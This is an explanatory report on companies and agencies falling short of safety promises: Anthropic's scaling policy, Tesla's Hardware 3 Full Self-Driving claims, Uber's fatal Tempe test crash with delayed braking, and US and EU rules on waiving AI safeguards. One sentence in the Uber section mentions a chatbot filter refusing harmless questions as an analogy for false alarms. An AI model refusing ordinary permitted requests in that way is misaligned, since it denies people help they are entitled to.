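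Evaluators who find a problem can report it, but they can't stop a release. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that Anthropic's interests and Amodei's moral concerns can't be aligned. Amodei partly concedes the point in his November essay, where he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and asks for regulators who can block releases. The White House accord that Anthropic and its main rivals signed in September is voluntary. California has a frontier AI law, SB 53, but Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for it, so promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy are not necessarily promises to the state.

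## Tesla's Hardware 3: cars too weak for the promised software

Anthropic could revise the safety policy it had written before a release, but Tesla made its promise to customers who then paid for it. Between 2019 and early 2023, Tesla built about 4 million cars with a computer called Hardware 3, which it said was powerful enough for the cars to drive themselves once the software was ready. Some buyers paid up to $15,000 in advance for that software, called Full Self-Driving (FSD). On 22 April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that Hardware 3 could not make the cars drive themselves.

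### What Tesla sold

At a press conference in October 2016, before Hardware 3 existed, Musk said that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for "Level 5 Autonomy". Tesla wrote on its website that all its cars had "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability", at a safety level substantially above a human driver's. Tesla also said that owners would only have to get in and name a destination, and that if they said nothing, the car would check their calendar. *Class Action Lawsuit Alleges Tesla Hardware Promises Were False* quotes all of these statements. When Tesla presented Hardware 3 in 2019, Musk said that only the software was missing. The hardware claim stayed on the website until August 2024, as Vadum (2026) reports in *Tesla Wins Round In FSD False-Ad Suit As Court Tosses Class Certification*.

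"Level 5" comes from a scale by the engineering association SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, so the driving is *supervised*. At Level 4, the car handles everything, including its own failures, within set limits such as one city or good weather. At Level 5, it does so anywhere a person could drive. Driving is *unsupervised* when the owner can stop watching. FSD in customers' cars has never gone beyond Level 2.

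A supervised driving system can have an excellent safety record and still be far from ready to drive alone, because the driver catches its mistakes. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles a system makes a mistake that would cause a major crash, and that drivers catch 499 of every 500 such mistakes (these figures are invented). The supervised system will have one major crash every 5 million miles, but the same system driving alone will have one every 10,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one about every 660,000 miles.

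### From an upgrade to an admission

When the previous computer, Hardware 2, turned out to be too weak, Tesla gave FSD buyers a free upgrade to Hardware 3. In January 2025 Musk seemed to promise the same again. He said Tesla would have to upgrade the computers of people who had bought FSD, and added, "That's going to be painful and difficult, but we'll get it done." In October 2025 the chief financial officer, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that "we have not completely given up on HW3". Six months later Tesla admitted that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". Quartz, which reports all three statements, adds that the cars would need new cameras as well as new computers.

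Musk blamed memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory. He said Hardware 3 has one eighth the bandwidth of its successor, Hardware 4.

### Why memory bandwidth limits the software

FSD is a neural network that turns camera images into steering and speed. The network is far too big to keep on the chip. Each of Hardware 3's accelerators, the circuits that do the network's arithmetic, has only 32 megabytes of fast memory of its own, according to Schilling (2026), in *Chipfehler*. The computer therefore has to fetch the weights from separate memory chips again and again as new images arrive. If it reads every weight once per frame, the largest network it can run is

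$W = \frac{B}{f}$

where *B* is the bandwidth and *f* the number of frames per second.

In an example with invented numbers, a computer that processes 20 frames a second and has a bandwidth of 64 gigabytes per second can read 3.2 gigabytes of weights per frame, while one with 512 gigabytes per second can read 25.6. If the slower computer ran a 25.6-gigabyte network, each frame would take 0.4 seconds, and a car at 100 km/h would travel 11 metres in that time.

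Chatbot operators can ease the same limit by reading the weights once and using them for many customers' answers, but a car serves only one driver. The limit is tighter for autoregressive networks, which produce their output in steps that each depend on the last. According to Dolphin Research's summary of the April call, Musk singled out these networks. If such a network took four steps per frame, the slower computer in the example would have to read the weights four times per frame, so they could total only 0.8 gigabytes.

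Tesla advertised a bandwidth of 68 gigabytes per second for the Hardware 3 chip in 2019. Hardware 4 has 224, which is only 3.3 times as much, so the advertised figure doesn't match the "one eighth". At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk attributed the mismatch to a hardware bug in a component that Tesla had licensed from another company, in the part of the chip that moves data around. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It was only supposed to be a 3x difference." *Tesla, Musk ammette il bug dell’Hardware 3* (2026) calculates that one eighth of Hardware 4's bandwidth would be about 28 gigabytes per second, roughly 40% of what Tesla advertised. At 20 frames a second, that allows 1.4 gigabytes of weights per frame, compared with 11.2 on Hardware 4.

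Musk didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla found the bug. The date matters because, if Tesla's engineers noticed it early, the company kept selling these cars, and the software for them, based on a specification it knew the chip didn't meet.

The bug is probably only part of the explanation. Without it, Hardware 3 would still have had less than a third of Hardware 4's bandwidth, and even Hardware 4 doesn't yet drive customers' cars unsupervised. When Tesla promised that its hardware would be enough, it couldn't have tested the claim, because nobody had written the software yet.

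### What V14 Lite recovers

Tesla had kept Hardware 3 cars on FSD version 12.6 since early 2025, while Hardware 4 cars got version 14 that October. On 29 June 2026 Tesla began sending Hardware 3 owners "V14 Lite", a smaller network distilled from the Hardware 4 version. Early-access drivers got it first, then Model 3 and Model Y owners generally, then some in South Korea. In early September Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the Model S and Model X version would follow soon, according to IT之家's *特斯拉确认：HW3版Model S/X即将迎来FSD V14 Lite* (2026).

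Distillation suits this job because the small network can copy much of the Hardware 4 network's behaviour without repeating the work that produced it. Tesla developed the Hardware 4 network with reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error, and with models too slow to run in a car. CleanTechnica's *Old Teslas Starting Getting Full Self-Driving v14 Lite* prints the full release notes, which list better handling of merges, pedestrians and traffic lights, fewer false slowdowns, and the ability to park and reverse.

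But a distilled network is likely to be weakest in situations that were rare in its training. A supervising driver can make up for some of that weakness, but an unsupervised car would have to handle those situations itself. Distillation also can't improve Hardware 3's cameras, and Hardware 4 has more and better ones. If a distant road sign is blurred in the older camera's image, a better teacher network won't make it sharper.

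In early December 2026 the two kinds of car compared like this:

| | Hardware 3 | Hardware 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest FSD version | V14 Lite | V14, with V15 reaching the first customers since 21 November |
| Parking, reversing and a choice of where to park | Yes | Yes |
| Adjustable driving style on city roads | Yes | Yes |
| Generated live view of the surroundings | No | With V15 |
| Driver must watch the road | Yes | Yes |
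| Unsupervised driving | Ruled out by Musk | Tesla hopes for the first customer cars around the second quarter of 2027 |

V14 Lite restored much of what an owner would notice on an ordinary drive. Tesla hasn't said whether Hardware 3 will get any of V15.

The two versions are much harder to compare by safety. Elluswamy said that V14 Lite brought "significantly improved safety" but gave no figure, and the reports on its release contain no independent one. Tesla's general safety figures don't settle the comparison. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives the company's count of about 6 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged. That is nine times the figure for the average American driver, but only about three times the figure for Teslas that people drove themselves with the active safety features on. Nobody outside Tesla has audited these numbers, and the FSD figure comes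 from driving with a human there to help.

### Retrofits, trade-ins and refunds

In April Tesla offered FSD buyers either a discount on a Hardware 4 car or a retrofit of their old one. Musk said that service centres would be far too slow for the retrofits, so Tesla would need "microfactories" in big cities, but he gave no date for building any. In July he suggested that an upgrade might make sense at some point, perhaps straight to AI5, the next generation of computer. In November he said that AI5 would go into Tesla's humanoid robots and that "Cars will remain at AI4" (Hardware 4).

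Before the October earnings call, shareholders' fifth most popular question was when owners would learn whether they could upgrade for free. Tesla answered nine other questions, some of them less popular, but not this one, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*.

At the December meeting, a shareholder asked whether owners could transfer their FSD to a new Hardware 4 car and get a discount for having waited. Musk said "Yes", without giving an amount, a date or any conditions. The discount would be new, but Tesla had already allowed such transfers several times, beginning in 2023 with what Musk called a one-time amnesty, according to UA.News' *Musk backs discount for Tesla owners transferring driver-assistance package*. The last programme covered cars that Tesla delivered by 31 March 2026, and Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)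 Transfer Program* page describes it as "no longer available".

For an owner who wanted a new Tesla anyway, a transfer with a good discount may be a fair deal. Other owners would have to spend tens of thousands of dollars to get something they have already bought. Tesla also benefits, because it sells a car and keeps a paying FSD customer. One of the goals in Musk's 2025 pay award is 10 million active FSD subscriptions, a count that includes people who bought the software outright. Tesla had 1.74 million in the third quarter.

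Cost may explain why Tesla hesitates. An estimated 300,000 owners of Hardware 3 cars paid for FSD. If a new computer, cameras and labour came to $3,000 a car (an invented figure), retrofitting their cars would cost $900 million, and retrofitting all 4 million Hardware 3 cars would cost $12 billion. Refunding those owners $7,000 each, the price one buyer paid in 2020, would cost $2.1 billion. TecnoAndroid's *Tesla AI3, Musk* reports that a retrofit has become more expensive since Musk first promised one, because a worldwide memory shortage has doubled the cost of making the Hardware 4 computer.

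The other 3.7 million or so owners have a weaker claim because they never paid for the software. But Tesla advertised their cars as having the hardware for it, and the option to add unsupervised driving later has turned out to be worthless.

### Courts and regulators

Owners are suing in several countries. The oldest case is that of Thomas LoSavio, a retired attorney in California who paid $8,000 for the software with a 2017 Model S. In 2025 a federal judge, Rita Lin, let about 3,000 Californian buyers sue as a group. On 16 October 2026 an appeals court reversed that decision without considering whether the hardware claim was false. The judges reasoned that everyone who buys a product sees its label, but an FSD buyer could complete the purchase without opening the web page that carried the claim. Lin had thought this mattered less for Tesla, which relies on its website and Musk's public statements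 rather than advertising like other carmakers. Her view seems closer to how people came to buy FSD, but it is difficult to prove for each of 3,000 people.

David Waller, who bought a 2020 Model S, has brought a newer case on behalf of FSD buyers whose cars have Hardware 1 to Hardware 3, and he can quote Musk's April admission. In an Australian class action that also covers braking faults and battery range, the parties were still exchanging documents in the summer, according to *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025). Claims Journal's *Tesla Faceing China Lawsuit Over FSD Feature* (2026) reports that a Beijing court has held a first hearing in a consumer suit. The largest group is European. Its claim, organized from the Netherlands, had 8,668 verified participants from 42 countries in November and seeks both the price of FSD and the cars' loss of value.

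At least twelve EU countries now allow the supervised version of FSD, but Tesla submitted only Hardware 4 to the Dutch vehicle authority for approval, according to documents described in UA.News' *Tesla did not answer shareholders about possible free HW3 upgrade*. An Italian who paid €7,500 for FSD in a Hardware 3 car therefore seems unlikely to get even that version in the first release.

### "Supervised", added afterwards

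In June 2026 Electrek's *Tesla retroactively added ‘supervised’ to FSD contracts owners signed years ago* reported that old purchase agreements in customers' online accounts now contained the word "supervised". The agreements customers had signed between 2016 and early 2024 were for "Full Self-Driving Capability", with no mention of supervision. Electrek confirmed the change with several owners. Some owners could no longer open the originals, including Oliver Abcarius, who had bought FSD in August 2019 for a 2018 Model 3. Gizmodo's *Tesla Owners Say Their Old FSD Contracts Were Quietly Changed* relies on the same reporting, so it isn't independent confirmation.

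The change could have an innocent cause. If Tesla's website inserts a product's current name into old agreements, renaming the product would change them all without anyone deciding to rewrite a contract. Whatever the cause, the new text probably doesn't change what Tesla owes, since one party normally can't alter a signed agreement alone, but it makes the original terms harder to prove for an owner who didn't save a copy. When Anthropic loosened its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it at least published both the old and new wording.

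Tesla has also loosened its definition of FSD in Musk's pay award, where the term covers any advanced system that offers "autonomous or similar functionality under specified driving conditions" (quoted in Gulf News' *Tesla*). The supervised system on sale today would fit that description.

### How much of the gap Tesla has closed

In Tesla's favour, owners in North America have a working driver-assistance system that got noticeably better in 2026 on a seven-year-old computer. Electrek's otherwise very critical *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars* calls this "a genuine achievement". Owners who mainly wanted help on long drives may be content with the system.

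Buyers answer that they could have had driver assistance for much less, and that they paid thousands of dollars because Tesla told them the car would one day drive itself. Theirs is the stronger argument, because Tesla described the product as a car that needs only a destination, and early buyers paid for it years before any supervised version was worth the price. Some of them will have sold or scrapped the car before Tesla settles what it owes them.

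For owners who can get it, V14 Lite has closed most of the gap in everyday features that opened between old and new Teslas in October 2025, but V15 is already opening another. Hardware 3 cars are no closer to the promised unsupervised driving than they were in April. A refund would compensate owners but wouldn't give them that capability. For now, neither would a free retrofit to Hardware 4, because drivers of Hardware 4 cars also have to watch the road.

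## Uber's test car in Tempe: automatic braking held back to avoid false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never braked hard. To avoid false alarms, Uber had programmed the software to hold back braking for a second in an emergency and rely on the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at her phone.

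The car was a test vehicle that nobody had bought, but Uber drove it among people who had not agreed to take part in the test. Uber built it from a Volvo XC90, which comes with automatic emergency braking, and in some respects the test car was worse at avoiding collisions than the ordinary Volvo.

### The last six seconds

The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes on a test route that Uber's fleet had covered about 50,000 times. It tracked its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

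| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
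| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency, and the pause begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Pause ends; alarm sounds and a gentle slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator starts to steer |

The car had slowed slightly because it was about to turn right at the next junction. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

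The software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions, so it never combined Herzberg's positions into a steady path across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing this way, and their training covered it.

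### Why the software waited

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity) or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called "action suppression". It held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the software alerting the driver at the start of this second, but according to the NTSB the alarm came only at the end.

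If the danger remained after the pause, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the software sounded the alarm and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

False alarms are a problem for a car, as they are for a chatbot filter that refuses harmless questions. Suppose a test car needs one emergency stop every 10,000 miles, but its sensors detect a non-existent obstacle every 100 miles. Without a pause before braking, 100 of its 101 emergency stops would be unnecessary, and each could cause a rear-end collision. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't link these collisions to sudden braking, but they show that unexpected braking is risky.

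A short pause helps because many false detections disappear when the sensors scan again. The NTSB accepted that the pause might be technically reasonable. The software's behavior afterward is much harder to justify. A hazard still detected after a full second of checking was less likely to be a false alarm, yet the software still wouldn't brake hard unless it could avoid the crash completely.

At 40 miles an hour, a car travels

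$\frac{40 \times 1{,}609}{3{,}600} \approx 18$ metres

in one second. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. When the alarm sounded, it was less than 4 metres away.

Removing the pause would probably not have been enough to prevent the crash. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment the pause began, its speed at impact would have been

$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8$ metres per second,

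or 18 mph, which a pedestrian is far more likely to survive than 39. But this assumes that the brakes reach full force instantly. Uber's limit on how quickly the force could build up meant that reaching it from nothing would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at over 30 mph. After the crash Uber made the limit four times as high, which would have brought the impact speed down to a little over 20 mph.

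### How the safeguards came to depend on one person

| Safeguard | What Uber did | Reason | Intended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Switched them off during automated driving | Radar interference, and no way to rank competing brake commands | Uber's software and the operator |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed it, and ruled out hard braking that could only soften a crash | False alarms | The operator |
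| A second operator | Removed in autumn 2017 | A tablet had simplified the work, and Uber wanted more cars on the road | The remaining operator |

Uber's explanation for turning off the Volvo system changed somewhat. In May 2018, Fortune (2018) reported that the company turned it off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The final NTSB report gives the technical reasons in the table, which came from Volvo and Uber. Both explanations may be true, since two systems that misread each other's radar could well make a car brake erratically.

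Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with its own system switched on. The driver would have heard a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking would have begun 1.4 seconds before it. In 17 versions the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The test car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the pedestrian system's speed range. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, sent a standard XC90 towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

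Uber reduced staffing by cutting the number of operators in the car from two to one. Previously, one person watched the road while another, in the passenger seat, recorded unusual events on a laptop. After Uber installed the tablet, one person did both jobs and occasionally had to look away from the road to make a note. A second operator could also have watched the road and discouraged the first from watching television. Fortune (2019) notes that General Motors' Cruise unit used two operators.

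### Why the operator didn't take over

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards where she had put the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

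She broke a clear company rule, but her job was also one that people do badly. The NTSB cites decades of research on *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. The better the machine works, the more likely its supervisor is to miss a failure. This operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. (Drivers using Tesla's supervised system have the same task.)

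Uber could have found out that she wasn't watching, because every test car had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and mostly did so after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, so it already knew about the problem when only one person was left in the car.

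According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to react. That estimate may be generous for someone supervising an automated car. Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, so an attentive operator might have spent part of that time waiting to see whether the car would brake by itself.

The alarm came too late to help the operator. She looked up about a second before the impact, before the alarm sounded, and began steering 0.02 seconds before the impact. She therefore took about one second to respond, while the alarm left her only about 0.2 seconds. An alarm at the start of the pause would have given her 1.2 seconds, barely enough to begin braking. She could have replaced the automatic brakes only if she had noticed the danger herself, well before the software did.

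### Blame, repairs and the end of the programme

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency, all results of an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

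The board's decision to blame the operator first is debatable. An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash, which supports the decision. But Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention, and lapses of attention are common enough to plan for. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash had been "predictable and avoidable".

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its testing there a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it drove only a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. By then it had made these changes:

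- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which brake command should take priority.
- The pause was gone, and the software braked hard even if it could only soften a crash.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for people crossing anywhere.
- Each car again had two operators. A camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
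- The unit had a separate safety department.

Uber had solved the radar conflict within nine months, so the Volvo system was not fundamentally incompatible with automated driving. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported that removing the pause had not increased false alarms. However, it was testing at 25 mph, where a car needs much less distance to stop and the software can wait longer for better evidence, so the false-alarm result doesn't show that the pause was unnecessary at 45 mph.

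Uber suspended the operator after the crash and laid her off when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but in 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. In December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles, in return for a stake in that company.

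### What the rules of 2026 would have revealed

In 2018, federal vehicle standards did not require cars to have automatic braking, so Uber did not violate them by switching off the Volvo's system. Arizona did not require an application to test a self-driving car with a person inside.

Today a company has to report a crash like this one. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, applies to the manufacturers and operators it names, and covers prototypes with a safety operator on board. They must file a report within five days of learning about a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and if any of the following happened:

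- someone died or went to hospital;
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user;
- an air bag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing, if the car had an automated driving system rather than driver assistance.

Companies must also file monthly reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems, including any likely to have caused more than $1,000 in property damage. A company that fails to report risks fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

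Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* defends the longer deadline because the one-day limit required staff to be available at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Before the first version of the order in 2021, some manufacturers had to report deaths only once a quarter, and only if someone had alleged a defect.

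These rules would not have revealed the disabled braking before Herzberg's death, because they require a company to report only after a crash. Many of Uber's earlier collisions would probably have qualified for reports. But in most of them, another driver hit Uber's car, and a regulator reading about those might have worried that the cars braked too much.

A safety standard could catch such a design in advance, but the United States still has none for automated driving. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for the first one, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). A planned federal rulemaking on how to assess these systems would begin by seeking public comment, according to its entry from OMB, the White House budget office. NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary oversight programme,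 AV STEP, in June, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

NHTSA has more control over Zoox, a robotaxi company whose cars don't meet some of the ordinary vehicle standards. In July, the agency exempted the cars on conditions that let it authorize their operation in stages. Uber's Volvos wouldn't have faced this kind of review, because they met the ordinary standards and needed no exemption.

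In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require every company testing self-driving cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate whether the safeguards are adequate. The package NHTSA announced in July 2026 does not include this. That month the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026). Either measure might have exposed Uber's decision if someone had asked which of the car's original safety systems were off and what had replaced them.

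## US waivers and EU accuracy declarations: the law on falling short

Uber didn't need anyone's permission to limit its test car's braking. For some AI systems, newer rules specify who may accept a known shortfall. A US federal agency can waive a safeguard for itself if it records the reason. The European Union's AI Act will require sellers of certain systems to declare an accuracy figure, and it has no provision for excusing a system that performs below that figure.

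### What US agencies must do

The US rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually called M-25-21, replaced a Biden-era memorandum, M-24-10, on 3 April 2025. M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management issued *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), which states that M-25-21 prevails wherever the two conflict.

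The safeguards apply to *high-impact* AI, meaning systems whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety, including their access to jobs, credit and government services. OMB presumes that some uses, such as diagnosing patients, are high-impact. An agency can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to its Chief AI Officer why the use doesn't meet the definition. National security systems and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

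For each high-impact use, the agency must:

1. test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects real use;
2. write an impact assessment, have someone who did not help develop the system review it, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk;
3. monitor the system in use, including for changes made after deployment;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
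6. offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
7. take feedback from users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

Only an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive one of these practices, after consulting other relevant officials. The officer must assess the risks of the particular system in its setting and find in writing that complying would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must send OMB the scope, justification and evidence within 30 days. It must also publish a summary, reconsider the waiver if the use changes significantly,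 and certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

OMB receives the report but does not have to approve the waiver, so an official at the agency that wants to skip the safeguard decides whether to grant it. Unlike a typical ISO concession, the waiver needs no end date, and an officer can renew it every year indefinitely. OPM's model waiver is stricter, with spaces for a duration and for the controls that remain in place, but agencies don't have to use it.

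### From 206 extensions to one known waiver

Under the earlier memorandum, agencies could ask OMB for more time. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* reports that by 16 December 2024, 206 of the 227 AI uses that agencies had identified as needing the safeguards had received extensions of up to a year. Agencies most often wanted more time to do independent evaluations, reduce newly discovered risks and do impact assessments. OMB considered why each agency was late, how it would limit the risk in the meantime, and whether switching the system off would interrupt a critical service.

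The final share may have been lower. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 351 uses in the 2024 inventory that affected rights or safety. Extensions covered 59% of those uses, assuming OMB granted no more.

Neither M-25-21 nor OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) provides an extension procedure. An agency that was not ready on 3 April 2026 could waive the missing practice, stop using the system, or decide that the safeguards did not apply to the system. The agency also had to publish its waiver summaries by that day. An agency must disclose how many practices it has waived for a system, even if it keeps that system out of the public inventory.

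There seems to be no official total of waivers under M-25-21. FedScoop, a government-technology news site, asked 28 agencies how they had met the risk management deadline, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* identifies only one waiver in use, at the Department of Energy. Most agencies' inventories do not mention waivers. The inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) states on its *Artificial Intelligence Reporting* page that its own office had none as of November 2025. The National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. Under the previous rules, the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) said that the department had no waivers to report and would not issue any for the time being.

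### The waiver at Los Alamos

The Energy Department's waiver covers a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department filled in the safeguard fields for the tool in its April 2026 inventory. Under independent review, it wrote: "Agency CAIO has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB." (CAIO stands for Chief AI Officer.)

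The waiver meant that nobody independent of the tool's development had to check its impact assessment for gaps. The sentence identifies the missing practice and the official who waived it, and confirms that OMB knows. It omits the date, the evidence, and which of the two permitted grounds applied. A review by a colleague seems unlikely to endanger anyone or stop work at a nuclear weapons laboratory. There could be a good reason for the waiver, such as a shortage of people allowed to see the documents, but the entry does not give one.

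The department also labels the tool "not high-impact", which would make the waiver unnecessary. The officer may have waived the review before someone downgraded the tool, or the laboratory may be applying the safeguards voluntarily. Four months later, OPM advised agencies to record waivers and findings that a tool is not high-impact in separate documents. A waiver lets an agency omit a safeguard that applies to the tool, but if the tool is found not to be high-impact, the safeguards don't apply at all.

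### Leaving the category

Agencies have decided far more often that the safeguards do not apply. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies judged 110 uses not to be high-impact even though they fell into a presumed high-impact category. Many agencies explained that the AI was not a "principal basis" for any decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings, who analysed the inventory, considers this definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, says it would be much easier to determine whether a system is part of a decision at all.

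Under OPM's advice on hiring, a candidate's AI-generated score is typically not a principal basis for a decision if an official checks it against the application and the scoring plan, then justifies the decision from those documents. If the official just signs off on the score, it is a principal basis. The same software can therefore need all seven practices in one office and none in another, depending on how carefully officials read the files, which an inventory entry can't show.

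Some of the changes agencies made around the 2026 deadline are easier to defend than others:

- The Department of Labor said that it had paused or discontinued every use that missed the standards, as the memorandum intends.
- The VA moved four high-impact uses back to the pre-deployment stage or retired them.
- The Energy Department relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards.
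- Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had previously published.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot". It also removed the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress".

The last two changes appeared in an inventory that the Department of Homeland Security posted in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department also made a change in the other direction, raising an airport-security screening tool to high-impact and publishing its safeguards.

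It is hard to tell from agencies' reports how many systems lack safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 were missing some of the required information. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reorganizes OMB's data, lists an established appeal process for only 16 of 445 high-impact uses. But OMB requires this information only for fully deployed systems, and many of the 445 were not fully deployed. For example, the VA accounts for 215 of the 445, and in April it had 90 in use.

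Both figures also come from inventories that agencies first published before the deadline. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* cites an outside analysis that found the FBI had not completed the required steps for any of its deployed high-impact uses, but the FBI legally still had time to do so. The VA has since filled in every safeguard field for its 90 systems. Agencies report this information themselves, so neither a completed field nor a blank one proves whether they did the work.

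### A declared figure in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to *high-risk* systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits, as well as safety components of some regulated products. Article 15 requires these systems to be suitably accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The *provider*, the organization that sells the system or puts it into service under its own name, must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured.

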